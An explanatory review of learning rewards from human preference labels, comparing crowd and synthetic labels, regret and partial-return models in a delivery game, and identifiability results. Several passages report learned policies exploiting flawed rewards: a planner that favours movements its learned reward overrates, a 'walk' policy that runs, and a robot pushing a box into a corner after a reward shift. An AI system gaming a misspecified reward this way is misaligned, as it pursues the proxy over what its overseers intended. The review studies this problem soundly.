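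The crowd called some pairs equal and the program never did, so every tie counts as a mismatch. A match rate of 0.58 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. The treatment of ties can change the match rate a lot. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) labelled clips of a robot arm opening a drawer. In one set of 300 pairs, the labeller called 18 per cent ties, and the labels matched the true ranking in 97.6 per cent of the rest. Counting ties as mismatches would lower the rate to 80 per cent.

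### Did ties help at the start?

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to its weaker preferences, especially its ties. In the first round the robot mostly flails, and neither clip looks much like walking. The crowd could call the two equally bad, while the program had to pick a winner. The labeller that could declare ties did well on Quadruped, which supports this explanation, though that was a different robot.

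As a partial test, the team also trained some new policies on the 100 first-round pairs that the fifty people agreed on most, and others on the 100 pairs they agreed on least.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping only the clear preferences made the policies worse on standing and walking. The crowd's lead over the program shrank to 0.01 on standing (0.55 against 0.54), and the crowd fell behind on walking (0.56 against 0.69). Ties may therefore carry useful information, but only in combination with clear choices, since training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results. The pairs that everyone agrees on may also be too obvious or too similar for the learner to gain much from them. The two selections also shared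 at least 27 pairs, because only 173 were usable.

A more direct test would let the program declare ties as often as the crowd did and check whether the gap closed. The study ran the program only as a perfect labeller, so it can't rule out that people rewarded movements that looked like a step towards standing or walking, much as they rewarded partial progress in Enduro.

Filtering labels for agreement did not help. It discarded half the data and, on two of the three tasks, produced a worse policy than choosing at random.

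### Why the crowd's policies fell behind

The team attributes the later gap to people finding it harder to choose once both clips look close to the target. A person watching two decent walks may miss a small difference in reward that the program can always detect.

People disagreed with each other less as training went on, although that explanation alone implies they should have disagreed more. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The team suggests that choosing became easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. In the last two rounds, the crowd agreed with the program less on walking but slightly more on standing, where the crowd's policies ended up furthest behind.

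People who agree more with each other but train worse policies may be agreeing on something other than the formula. For standing, for example, three quarters of the posture score depends on torso height, with full marks at 1.2 metres. A robot that holds its torso perfectly upright at 0.9 metres, with its legs bent, scores only 0.67. Someone asked which robot is standing better might see little difference between that pose and one at full height. The crowd's standing policies stayed at about 0.6 throughout, as one would expect if they had settled into such a pose, but the study doesn't report torso heights.

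The gap opened when the labels stopped, and the policies then trained for another 310,000 steps on a reward that nobody could correct. Labelling ended for both learners, so that alone can't explain why one did worse, but it could have magnified any flaws in the crowd's learned reward. Collecting labels until step 500,000 would have shown whether people could still guide the robot's training at that stage.

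### Judging a description, scoring a formula

The policy trained on the crowd's "walk" labels ran instead of walking. The published stills show both of the robot's feet off the ground at once. The formula for walking doesn't penalise this, because any speed above one metre per second earns the maximum reward. A labeller who marked down a running robot for not walking would have followed the description correctly but contradicted the formula.

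The scores measure how well each policy did by a formula that only the program used, so the crowd's lower scores don't measure human error. To find out how well the policies did what people had asked for, the team would also have needed people to judge the final policies.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) had the same person write the reward and label the clips, which removed one possible source of confusion. The task was to fly a drone in vertical loops. The formula rewarded speed around a circle and penalised leaving the plane of the circle or sending jerky commands to the motors. Excluding ties, that person's labels matched the formula on only 60.7 per cent of pairs. The policy trained on those labels still flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone.

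This labeller can't have misunderstood the task. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula didn't capture qualities such as smoothness and timing, which people perceive as a whole. But they note that a viewer can't see control-level quantities such as the drone's rotation rates or energy use, and that a manoeuvre looks different from different angles. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from quantities that the formula measured but the labeller couldn't see.

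Cao and colleagues had five volunteers answer 400 questions comparing clips of a robot arm opening a window, and displayed each clip's total true reward above it as a reference for doubtful cases. The researchers give an example in which the clip with the higher total looks clumsy or indirect, and report that "in comparisons of this kind" most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total. That claim covers only pairs like the example, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 400 questions involved such pairs. The observation is still telling, because a visible score should push people towards agreeing with it.

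Researchers often treat such disagreement as noise, but random errors can only push its rate towards 50 per cent. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60 and 55 per cent of pairs in two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen, and describes the labels as exceptionally noisy. Unless ties count as contradictions, the 60 per cent rate suggests that people were consistently judging something other than the true reward.

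### What synthetic labels can stand in for

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are good enough for developing and comparing algorithms, at least up to the final round. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides further evidence for this by comparing synthetic and human labels on seven robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human labels, although on one dataset of a two-legged walker it fell from 108 to 91.

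But each of these comparisons used a single algorithm. Researchers mostly use synthetic labels to decide which of several algorithms is best, which works only if the algorithms rank the same with human labels. Cao and colleagues' window task offers a little evidence that they do. With the five volunteers' labels, their method, which adds a learned correction to a rough handwritten reward, beat PEBBLE, as it had with synthetic labels on other tasks.

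Checking how often people and the program agree doesn't settle the matter either. Human labels matched the program's least often for running, yet the resulting policies were closest in performance after the first round. Bakshi and Bose found the opposite problem with their drawer, where closer agreement came with worse results. Their robot simulated 256 action sequences at every step and favoured those that the learned reward rated highest. With 500 synthetic labels and a strong preference for the top-rated sequences, the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With one author's 300 labels, which matched the true ranking more closely, it stayed shut in all 20. The robot had found movements that the learned reward overrated, a problem that measuring agreement on recorded clips did not reveal. When the robot favoured the top-rated sequences only slightly, it opened the drawer every time with the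 same human labels.

Even researchers who think that people don't judge clips by summed reward may have to simulate labels that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that regret predicts human choices better than summed reward does. But to compute regret, they would need to know the best available action in every situation. That would take an extremely large amount of computation in their tasks, which include setting pandemic lockdown rules and dosing insulin for a simulated patient. Hiring experts to label the results would also have cost too much.

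Their solution was to compare whole episodes. Summed reward misrepresents people's judgements of short clips partly because it ignores where each clip starts and ends. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat complete episodes as starting and ending in the same state, which removes this difference, so regret and summed reward give the same preferences when actions have predictable results. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would judge entire episodes by regret. Comparing whole episodes also makes the learner's task much harder. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, and the learner has to work out from a single label which of them made one episode better than the other.

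## A delivery game whose reward was taught to the labellers

The people who judged the walking robot never saw the formula that scored it. When their judgments disagreed with the formula, they might have misjudged a clip or wanted something different from what the formula rewarded. Knox and colleagues removed most of that doubt by teaching people the true reward before they labelled anything. They built a small driving game, explained what each event in it was worth, and asked people to compare short clips of play. They wanted to know whether people who understand the reward judge a clip by the rewards collected in it or by how well the van was driven.

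### The game

The player drives a yellow delivery van around a town of 10 by 10 cells, moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. A round ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep.

| Event | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep | −50 |
| Any other move on white road | −1 |
| Any other move on brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1, on top of the road cost |
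| Roadblock in the cell | −1, on top of the road cost |

If the van drives into a house or off the edge of the map, it stays where it is but is still charged for the road surface. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but a coin can at best cancel the cost of the road, so the van can't make money by driving in circles. From every cell in the town, the best plan is to head for the destination.

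Everything that affects the true reward is visible on the screen, unlike the torques in the robot tasks. The team also wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most cells, because they think many real tasks are like this.

### Teaching and screening the labellers

The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and described the aim as getting the best financial outcome for the van. Between pages of instructions, subjects drove the van through practice towns, each teaching one or two rules. They finished with two rounds in the town that the clips came from.

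Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Subjects could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the team discarded the "can't tell" answers.

After labelling, participants answered a survey of seven questions, such as what happens when the van hits a sheep. The team dropped everyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7, a threshold they chose by looking at the distribution of scores. They also dropped anyone who had ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Of the 143 participants, 58 failed the survey and another 35 were dropped for preferring a clip with a sheep collision. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs.

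The team chose the pairs deliberately instead of sampling play at random. They listed every possible three-move segment in the town and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They then selected pairs with a wide range of differences in partial return and in the values of the start and end states, and made sure to include many on which the two preference models favour different segments. This first batch produced about four fifths of the labels. They added a second batch to help the partial-return model learn a usable reward.

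### Regret

The alternative to partial return is *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible driving. The calculation is simplest when every move has a predictable result, as in the delivery game. Let V(s) be the value of state s under an optimal policy, which here means the most that the van can still earn from that cell. For a segment that starts in state s₀, ends in state sₙ and has partial return R,

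regret = V(s₀) − (R + V(sₙ)).

V(s₀) is the most the van could have earned from the start of the clip. The sum in brackets is what it earned during the clip plus the most it can still earn afterwards. The difference is the money the driver wasted. It is zero if every move was optimal and positive otherwise.

Suppose the van is on white road, five moves from its destination. The best it can do is make four moves at −1 each and collect 50 on the fifth, so the value of this state is 46. In one clip it drives three moves towards the destination, and in the other, three moves directly away.

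| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 46 | 46 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Moves still needed at the end | 2 | 8 |
| Value at the end | 49 | 43 |
| Regret | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 | 46 − (−3 + 43) = 6 |

Each wrong move adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the move itself and 1 for the extra move needed to undo it.

Knox and colleagues kept the logistic rule and replaced partial return with negated regret:

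P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the partial-return model gives each a probability of 0.50. The regret model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−6)) = 0.998 to the clip in which the van drives towards its destination.

The models can also favour opposite clips. Suppose the three cells leading away from the destination each hold a coin. Driving over them gives a partial return of 0, against −3 for driving towards the destination, so the partial-return model gives the coin route a probability of 0.95. But the van then has to come back. It can return over the same coins, so the value at the end of the clip is 45. The regret is 46 − (0 + 45) = 1, so the regret model gives the coin route a probability of only 0.27.

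As with the whole insulin episodes, the two models agree when moves are predictable and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the round.

### Good decisions and good luck

The formula above needs a correction when moves have random results, because a bad decision can turn out well. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor investment, even for the person who wins. The corrected version judges each action by its average result instead of by what happened next:

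regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A(sₜ, aₜ).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *optimal advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero if a is the best action in s. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the expected return lost by taking a instead of the best action. When the results of actions are predictable, this formula gives the same answer as the simpler one.

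In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) made the difference matter by adding tunnels to the delivery game that send the van to another tunnel at random. Suppose a van is three moves from its destination, in a position with value 48. It enters a tunnel, for a reward of −1, and is equally likely to come out one move from the destination, at value 50, or 21 moves away, at value 30. The expected return from entering is −1 + (50 + 30) / 2 = 39, so the regret is 48 − 39 = 9 wherever the van comes out. The simpler formula gives 19 for the far exit and −1 for the near one, and the negative regret wrongly implies that entering the tunnel was better than the optimal move.

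It isn't obvious which version describes people better. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The labels from the original game can't settle this, because all its moves were predictable. In the tunnel version, ten people whom nobody had tried to steer towards either approach chose the clip favoured by the simpler formula 67.8 per cent of the time and the one favoured by the corrected formula 65.9 per cent of the time, a difference too small to settle the question.

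### How well each model predicts the labels

Knox and colleagues gave each preference model the true reward and measured how well it predicted the 1,812 labels. They also fitted a separate reward multiplier for each model. To avoid testing a model on the labels used to fit its multiplier, they split the labels into ten parts, fitted the multiplier on nine, tested the model on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

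| Preference model | Average cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Probability of 0.5 for every choice | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, each with a fitted weight | 0.55 |

Regret predicted the labels better than partial return, but neither did very well. Partial return's loss of 0.62 is what a model would get if it gave every observed choice a probability of 0.54, and regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of 0.56.

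Two features of the dataset keep these figures high. Each label of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the total loss under either model, however well the model predicts the labeller's choices. The team had also chosen many pairs on which the models disagree, and whenever the labeller prefers one clip in such a pair, at least one model must have favoured the other. The losses therefore show which model does better on disputed pairs, but the gap might be smaller on ordinary ones.

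The regret model scores a segment by adding its partial return and end value and subtracting its start value, all with equal weight. The last row of the table comes from a more flexible model, which learns a separate weight for each of these three quantities. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. The corresponding weights are 1 and −1 in the regret model, and both are 0 in the partial-return model.

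People therefore gave almost as much weight to where a clip ended as to what the van earned on the way. They adjusted for where it started only about half as much as regret would require. A labeller who followed regret would give a van no credit for starting closer to its destination than another van, but these labellers seem to have given it some.

The fitted weights also show how noisy the labels were. Before scaling, the weight on the end value was 0.32. In the example with the van five moves from its destination, the clips differ only in their end values, by 6. The flexible model therefore gives the better clip a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.32 × 6)) = 0.87, compared with 0.998 when the dollar amounts are used directly in the formula.

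Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues added a fixed chance of a random answer to all three models and fitted its size to the data, but this did not change any of the losses.

### Holding partial return constant

A lower loss doesn't prove that start and end states affect people's choices separately from partial return. The team tested this more directly by comparing pairs with the same difference in partial return. If people judged clips only by the rewards collected in them, they would be equally likely to choose A in all these pairs, however much each van's prospects had improved or worsened during its clip.

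The researchers measured those prospects by subtracting the value of a segment's start state from the value of its end state. In the earlier example, this change is +3 for the van that drives towards its destination and −3 for the one that drives away. The researchers then checked whether people were more likely to choose a segment when its change in value was larger.

Only two groups of pairs were suitable, one in which the partial returns differed by 1 and one in which they differed by 2. Each had more than 30 labels and included both pairs in which regret favoured the clip with the lower partial return and pairs in which it favoured the clip with the higher one. In both groups, labellers tended to choose a clip more often when its change in value was larger, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 and a p-value below 0.0001. A rank correlation is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and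 1 when they match perfectly.

The p-value is probably too small, because each person contributed dozens of labels and one person's labels tend to follow the same habits. Still, the result is hard to explain if people simply add up the rewards in a clip.

This is much weaker evidence that the labellers calculate regret. On this map, the value of a cell depends mostly on how far it is from the destination. Someone who asks only whether the van got closer will give nearly the same answers as someone who works out the best route from each cell. Their answers would differ on a map where the shortest route is expensive, for example because it runs over brick, but the study doesn't analyse such cases separately.

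### How much the teaching settles

The labellers in this study were told that a coin is worth a dollar and a sheep costs fifty. If they prefer the van that drives towards its destination, the reason can't be their own idea of good driving that the true reward ignores, as it might have been with the walking robot. Poor predictions are therefore evidence against the preference model.

But the comprehension survey did not test whether people knew the amounts. Its questions covered only the rules, such as whether the round ends when the van hits a roadblock. A subject could pass while believing that the destination pays 20 dollars instead of 50. Most such errors would do little harm here, because any large prize makes the destination worth driving to. Errors about small amounts, such as the price of brick compared with that of a roadblock, would have affected more labels.

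The sheep test gives a rough idea of how carefully people answered. Of the 85 people who passed the survey, 35 preferred a collision at least once, even though collisions carry the largest penalty in the game. Some of them may have pressed the wrong key once in 50 answers. Those who remained had avoided that mistake but probably made others that were harder to detect.

Hard-to-find routes cause a different kind of error. The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal driving when they see it, but the team designed the game so that they often wouldn't. When labellers misjudge the best route, their labels don't match the true regret, so the regret model fits those labels less well. It still did better in the comparison. Its advantage could disappear in a task that ordinary viewers understand less well, such as chess, where someone who barely knows the game can count captured pieces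 but can't tell whether a move was a mistake.

Screening people by their answers could have biased the comparison the other way. The sheep test looks harmless, since both models strongly predict that people will avoid a collision. The survey is less neutral, because two of its seven questions were about whether it is ever a good choice to hit a roadblock or to enter the brick area, and the correct answer to both was "yes, in certain circumstances". People who look ahead will see that a cell with a penalty can be part of the best route, while people who judge each move by its immediate penalty may not. The survey may therefore have removed some of the people whose labels would have fitted partial return best. The effect was probably limited, because someone who got only these two questions wrong would still have scored 5 and passed. The paper doesn't report the comparison on all 143 people,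 which would show how much the screening mattered.

The instructions may also have encouraged people to look ahead, because subjects were told to get the best financial outcome for the van, which depends on the whole round. Christiano and colleagues' Atari contractors were instead told to judge only what happened within the clip. Each set of instructions favoured one of the two models, so neither study shows how people would judge clips without guidance.

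### New labellers in the same game

Later data from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues help with some of these doubts. Their study was about changing how people label, but it included untreated control groups. Most people in those groups judged the delivery game. Another group learned that game and then judged a similar one about a spaceship, with different rewards. The table shows how often each model favoured the clip that people chose.

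| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, first group | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery game, second group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Spaceship game | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Most clips in these experiments consisted of random moves, so the researchers had not selected them to set the two models against each other. The control groups were asked "Which path do you prefer?", and during practice they had seen a running "score so far", which is the partial return. If anything, this should have favoured the partial-return model, but the regret model still did better by 13 to 15 percentage points.

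Some of that gap may come from ties. Any two clips of three moves on plain white road have the same partial return, so the partial-return model often predicts no preference, and the figures depend on how the analysis counted ties. The two clips in each pair also started from the same cell, so these labels give no evidence about how people treat different starting points. The screening problem also remains, because the team excluded 20 of the 39 people recruited for the two delivery-game groups.

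The same paper describes another control group, which is probably the original dataset with a few labels missing, judging by its size (50 people and 1,793 labels). Everyone in that group saw an "opportunity cost" while practising, which was the van's regret under another name. Knox and colleagues don't mention such a display, but if their subjects saw it, they may have learned to think about regret before labelling any clips, which would be a flaw in the original study. The newer groups saw only the score, so they are better evidence that people take a clip's ending into account without prompting.

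### Induced value in economics

Economists have long had a similar problem. To test a theory of how markets set prices, they need to know what each trader wants, which is hidden in real markets. They solve this by running experiments in which they choose what each trader wants. An experimenter might tell a buyer that one unit of a fictitious good is worth $10 and pay the buyer the difference between $10 and the purchase price. The buyer may have no interest in the good, but now has a reason to act as if it were worth exactly $10.

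In *Experimental economics*, the economist Vernon Smith (1976) set out the theory behind this method, known as *induced value*. He argued that studying "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory can help develop and test theories of the whole economy. The method relies on people choosing the option that pays more when two options differ only in how much money they pay. Healy's (2026) course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, still present Smith's work as the theory of incentivised experiments.

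As in this method, the experimenter in the delivery study chose the reward and knew it exactly, but the subjects' pay did not depend on it. The team paid everyone a flat $5, set to give a typical worker about $15 an hour, regardless of how they drove or how carefully they labelled. Knox and colleagues taught their subjects the reward but gave them no financial reason to adopt it, which may partly explain why so many failed the screening.

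It would have been easy to pay labellers a bonus based on the van's earnings in the practice rounds. That would have given them a reason to learn the rules, but not to label carefully afterwards.

Paying for the labels themselves is harder, because the study was trying to find out how people judge a clip, and the payment rule can determine that in advance. If the experimenter pays subjects whatever the van earns in the clip they choose, the subjects have a reason to pick the clip with the higher partial return. If the experimenter instead lets the van drive on to its destination and pays out the total, the subjects have a reason to consider where the clip ends.

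Experimenters could avoid this by training a policy on each subject's labels and paying a bonus based on how much the van then earns under the true reward. Subjects would have a stake in the reward but could judge the clips however they liked. But they might start choosing the answers they thought would teach the algorithm best, which may not be the clips they prefer.

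## What the labels can reveal about the true reward

Regret predicted the delivery labels better than partial return did. But a learner has to infer the reward from the labels, and the labels might not determine it even if the preference model describes people well. Knox and colleagues therefore asked what a learner could recover from unlimited labels if people followed each model perfectly, then tested what it could recover from the labels they had.

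### Unlimited labels

Suppose a labeller follows a preference model exactly and judges every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. The learner knows that model and picks a reward function that fits the labels as well as possible. The preference model is *identifiable* if every such reward function has the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the task and the segment length. The learned reward values may still differ from the true ones.

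Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. Regret is zero for optimal segments and positive for all others, so a learner that ranks all the segments from unlimited labels will rank the optimal ones highest. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, because a robot that has just acted optimally can keep doing so until the segment ends. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. A learned reward that reproduces the labels must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal actions.

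This argument depends only on which segment has lower regret, so it holds whether the labeller always picks that segment or picks it only more often than not.

Partial return has no such fixed limit. It is the sum of the rewards over a segment's few steps, and the segment with the highest sum may not contain the best actions available. Knox and colleagues describe three situations in which even unlimited labels based on partial return don't determine the best policy.

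### Gambles, constants and discounts

Suppose a robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. If the win is only 9, the average is −0.5 and the robot should play safe. In both cases, a labeller who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. The labels are therefore the same, and the learner can't tell from them whether the robot should gamble.

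A labeller who judges by regret compares the decisions. When the win is 11, gambling has zero regret however it turns out, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. When the win is 9, playing safe has zero regret and gambling has a regret of 0.5. This works only if regret measures an action by its average result. The simpler version of regret, which uses the actual outcome, has the same problem as partial return.

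Noiseless labels can also fail to reveal the best behaviour in a task with no randomness. Suppose a robot can leave a maze in one step with a reward of −3, or in two steps with equal rewards. If each of the two steps has a reward of −1, the longer route is better (−2 against −3), but if each has a reward of −2, the direct exit is better (−3 against −4). A labeller who compares single steps ranks either step of the longer route above the direct exit in both cases, so the labels don't show which route is better. Longer segments would solve the problem here, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed segment length.

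In the second situation, a constant c is added to the reward at every step. The partial return of an n-step segment rises by nc, so two segments of equal length gain the same amount and the probability of choosing each one stays the same. The best policy may still change if episodes can end at different times. If a robot gets a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches its goal, it should go straight there. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, so the robot gets more reward the longer it stays away. Noise in the labels doesn't help tell the two rewards apart, because both give exactly the same probabilities.

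*Parenting* (2019) describes a case where such a shift makes a robot cause damage. The robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. Going around the box gives a total of 1, and pushing it gives 0. If every step's reward falls by 1, going around gives −6 and pushing gives −5, because going around takes two more steps. The robot now earns more by pushing the box, and the learner could not have detected the shift from comparisons of equal-length clips.

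Regret labels reveal a constant shift in the reward when the shift changes which actions are best, because it then also changes which segments have zero regret.

The third situation involves the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in three steps. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46, so the robot should wait. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.25, so the robot should take the reward of 1 now.

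A one-step segment contains only an immediate reward, so its partial return doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, and labels based on partial return can't reveal γ. Regret depends on γ even for a single step, because it includes the value of what comes afterwards. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known methods for training chatbots use one-step segments. In practice, the developer has to choose γ separately.

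### How noise can help

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards a learner can tell apart using different kinds of data. It assumes that labellers judge by summed reward and that the learner knows the discount factor.

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown about the reward | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
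|---|---|---|
| Logistic choices between segments of any length | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Logistic choices between complete episodes | Rewards for unreachable moves, and potential shaping | Yes |
| Noiseless choices between segments | At least the scale; in some tasks, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over complete episodes | Scale, rewards for unreachable moves, and potential shaping | Yes |

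*Potential shaping* adds a bonus when the robot enters a state and subtracts it when the robot leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. This changes individual rewards but not the best policy. A *lottery* here is a set of possible episodes with a probability for each.

A learner gets more information from noisy labels than from perfect ones because, under the logistic rule, the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the two rewards. In the gamble, a labeller would prefer the safe option to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 judgements, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. The labeller would prefer a loss of 10 to the safe option about once in 22,000. The learner could compare these rates to work out whether the win is larger than the loss, but it would need tens of thousands of judgements of the same pair.

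Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy labels depend heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such noise an "undesirable crutch", because it is usually meant to represent human error. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) raises a further doubt, which is that choice frequencies may reflect labellers' attention as well as the reward. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the gap in reward could be 1, or it could be 2 with labellers half as attentive. If attention can vary from pair to pair, any reward function that orders the options correctly can explain the labels, so the frequencies reveal no more than noiseless labels would.

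Knox and colleagues tested gambles in small grid worlds, using 3,000 pairs of segments for each. The robot could end an episode in a safe cell worth 50 or in a cell that gave a win or a loss with equal probability. Learning from regret labels led to near-optimal policies in every grid. With partial-return labels, the learner failed in all ten grids where the win was 1,000 and the loss was 50, whether or not the labels were noisy. When the win was 100 and the loss was 1,000, it failed in all ten grids with noiseless labels and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. Mistakes about the gamble can hardly explain that success, because the outcomes differed by about 50 or more and the logistic rule almost never produces a mistake when the gap is that large.

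If people compare lotteries, the learner doesn't need noise in their labels. When they prefer a fifty-fifty gamble to the safe option, that directly shows which one the robot should choose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers a similar kind of feedback, in which people compare two policies by their average returns. But such comparisons are harder for labellers, who would have to judge a range of possible outcomes instead of two clips.

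The same problem arises in choosing between language models when one gives better answers to some prompts and worse answers to others. Labels on individual answers don't show how much improvement on one prompt would make up for a worse answer on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, for this reason, no algorithm using only such labels can always pick the model that people like best.

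### What regret leaves open

Regret labels determine the best policy but not the reward itself, which matters if the environment changes. In the gamble, the labels are the same whether the rewards for winning and losing are 11 and −10 or 1 and 0, because both pairs average 0.5. Suppose the true rewards are 11 and −10, the robot learns 1 and 0, and the chance of winning later falls to one in four. The robot still takes the gamble because its average under the learned reward is 0.25, but its true average is −4.75. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data reveal only average rewards, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the outcome probabilities have changed.

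The proof for regret also assumes that the labeller knows the best way to act. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give an example in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The labeller wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the learner knows the grid doesn't work this way and assumes the labeller knows it too, the learner will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

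Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is its partial return plus the labeller's estimate of what will follow. The learner fits both the reward and this estimate. In the treasure example, the labeller's mistake would affect the learned estimate but not the learned reward. They prove that this separation works if people's choices between segments are consistent with some belief about how events will continue.

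Knox and colleagues had tried a similar score on their human labels, adding partial return to the true optimal value of the end state. Learning with regret did at least as well as learning with this score at every training-set size. But they also assumed that people know the best way to continue, so the result is weak evidence of how well the bootstrapped return works when people have false beliefs.

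### Calculating regret quickly

The best possible behaviour may change each time the learner adjusts the reward, so calculating regret exactly would mean solving the task again after every adjustment.

Knox and colleagues avoided this with *successor features*, which are the expected totals of each reward feature when an agent follows a policy from a given state onward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of six known features, such as coins and roadblocks, so the policy's value from that state is the same weighted sum of its successor features.

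For example, when the van is five moves from its destination, driving straight there is worth 46 under the true reward. Another policy, which makes six moves on white road and passes one coin before arriving, is worth −6 + 1 + 50 = 45. If the learner considers a reward in which a coin is worth 3, the second policy's value becomes 47. The learner can compare the policies again by arithmetic, without planning a new route.

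The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate many random reward functions and find an optimal policy for each.
2. Calculate each policy's successor features for every state, both before and after each possible first action.
3. For the reward currently being considered, estimate the best value of each state and action from the best-scoring policy in the collection. In practice, the algorithm uses an average weighted heavily towards the best policies, so that the estimate changes smoothly.
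4. Use these values to calculate regret, compare the predicted choices with the labels, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The best policy in the collection can't do better than an optimal one, so the approximation can underestimate values if the collection lacks a good policy. For the delivery map, the researchers collected policies from 70 reward functions and removed any that were also optimal under the true reward, so that the learner wouldn't start with a solution. The method still took more computing time than learning with partial return, and its loss fluctuated during training, so the researchers kept the weights with the lowest loss.

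Both models learned weights for the same six features. In larger environments, choosing the features and a good collection of policies may be difficult.

### A hundred grid worlds

The team first tested learning with synthetic labels on 100 randomly generated maps, which varied in size, layout and reward. They used each preference model to label the same pairs of three-move segments, then trained it on its own labels. The table shows the number of maps where this produced a near-optimal policy (a normalised return above 0.9).

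| Number of labels | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The paper doesn't state whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless labels, but regret did better at every dataset size with both kinds. The differences in return were statistically significant except with three labels.

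These results show that regret labels would be more informative if people could give them. They don't show which model describes people better, because each model learned from a labeller that followed it exactly. The advantage of regret also depended on segment length. In a separate test on 30 maps with noiseless labels, the partial-return model improved greatly as segments grew from 1 to 20 moves, and at 20 moves it did about as well as the regret model. Longer segments include more of an action's consequences, so summing the rewards within a segment misses less.

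### The delivery labels

Unlike the earlier labeller, the human labellers did not follow the learner's preference model. Knox and colleagues randomly divided the 1,812 human labels from the delivery game into training sets of equal size, fitted a reward to each set, and scored each resulting policy under the true reward.

The regret model's main advantage was that it needed fewer labels. With 20, 50 or 100 sets, each containing about 91, 36 or 18 labels, it reached near-optimal performance more often than the other model. With ten or fewer sets, each containing at least 181 labels, both models always did so. The regret model still usually had the higher return, except on three of the ten sets of 181 labels, but with that many labels both models' returns were above 0.9.

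The difference in returns was statistically significant with 20 and 50 sets (p = 0.007 and 0.003) but not with 100 (p = 0.076). All the sets came from the same 50 people judging the same map, so they don't show how much the advantage would vary with different people or another task.

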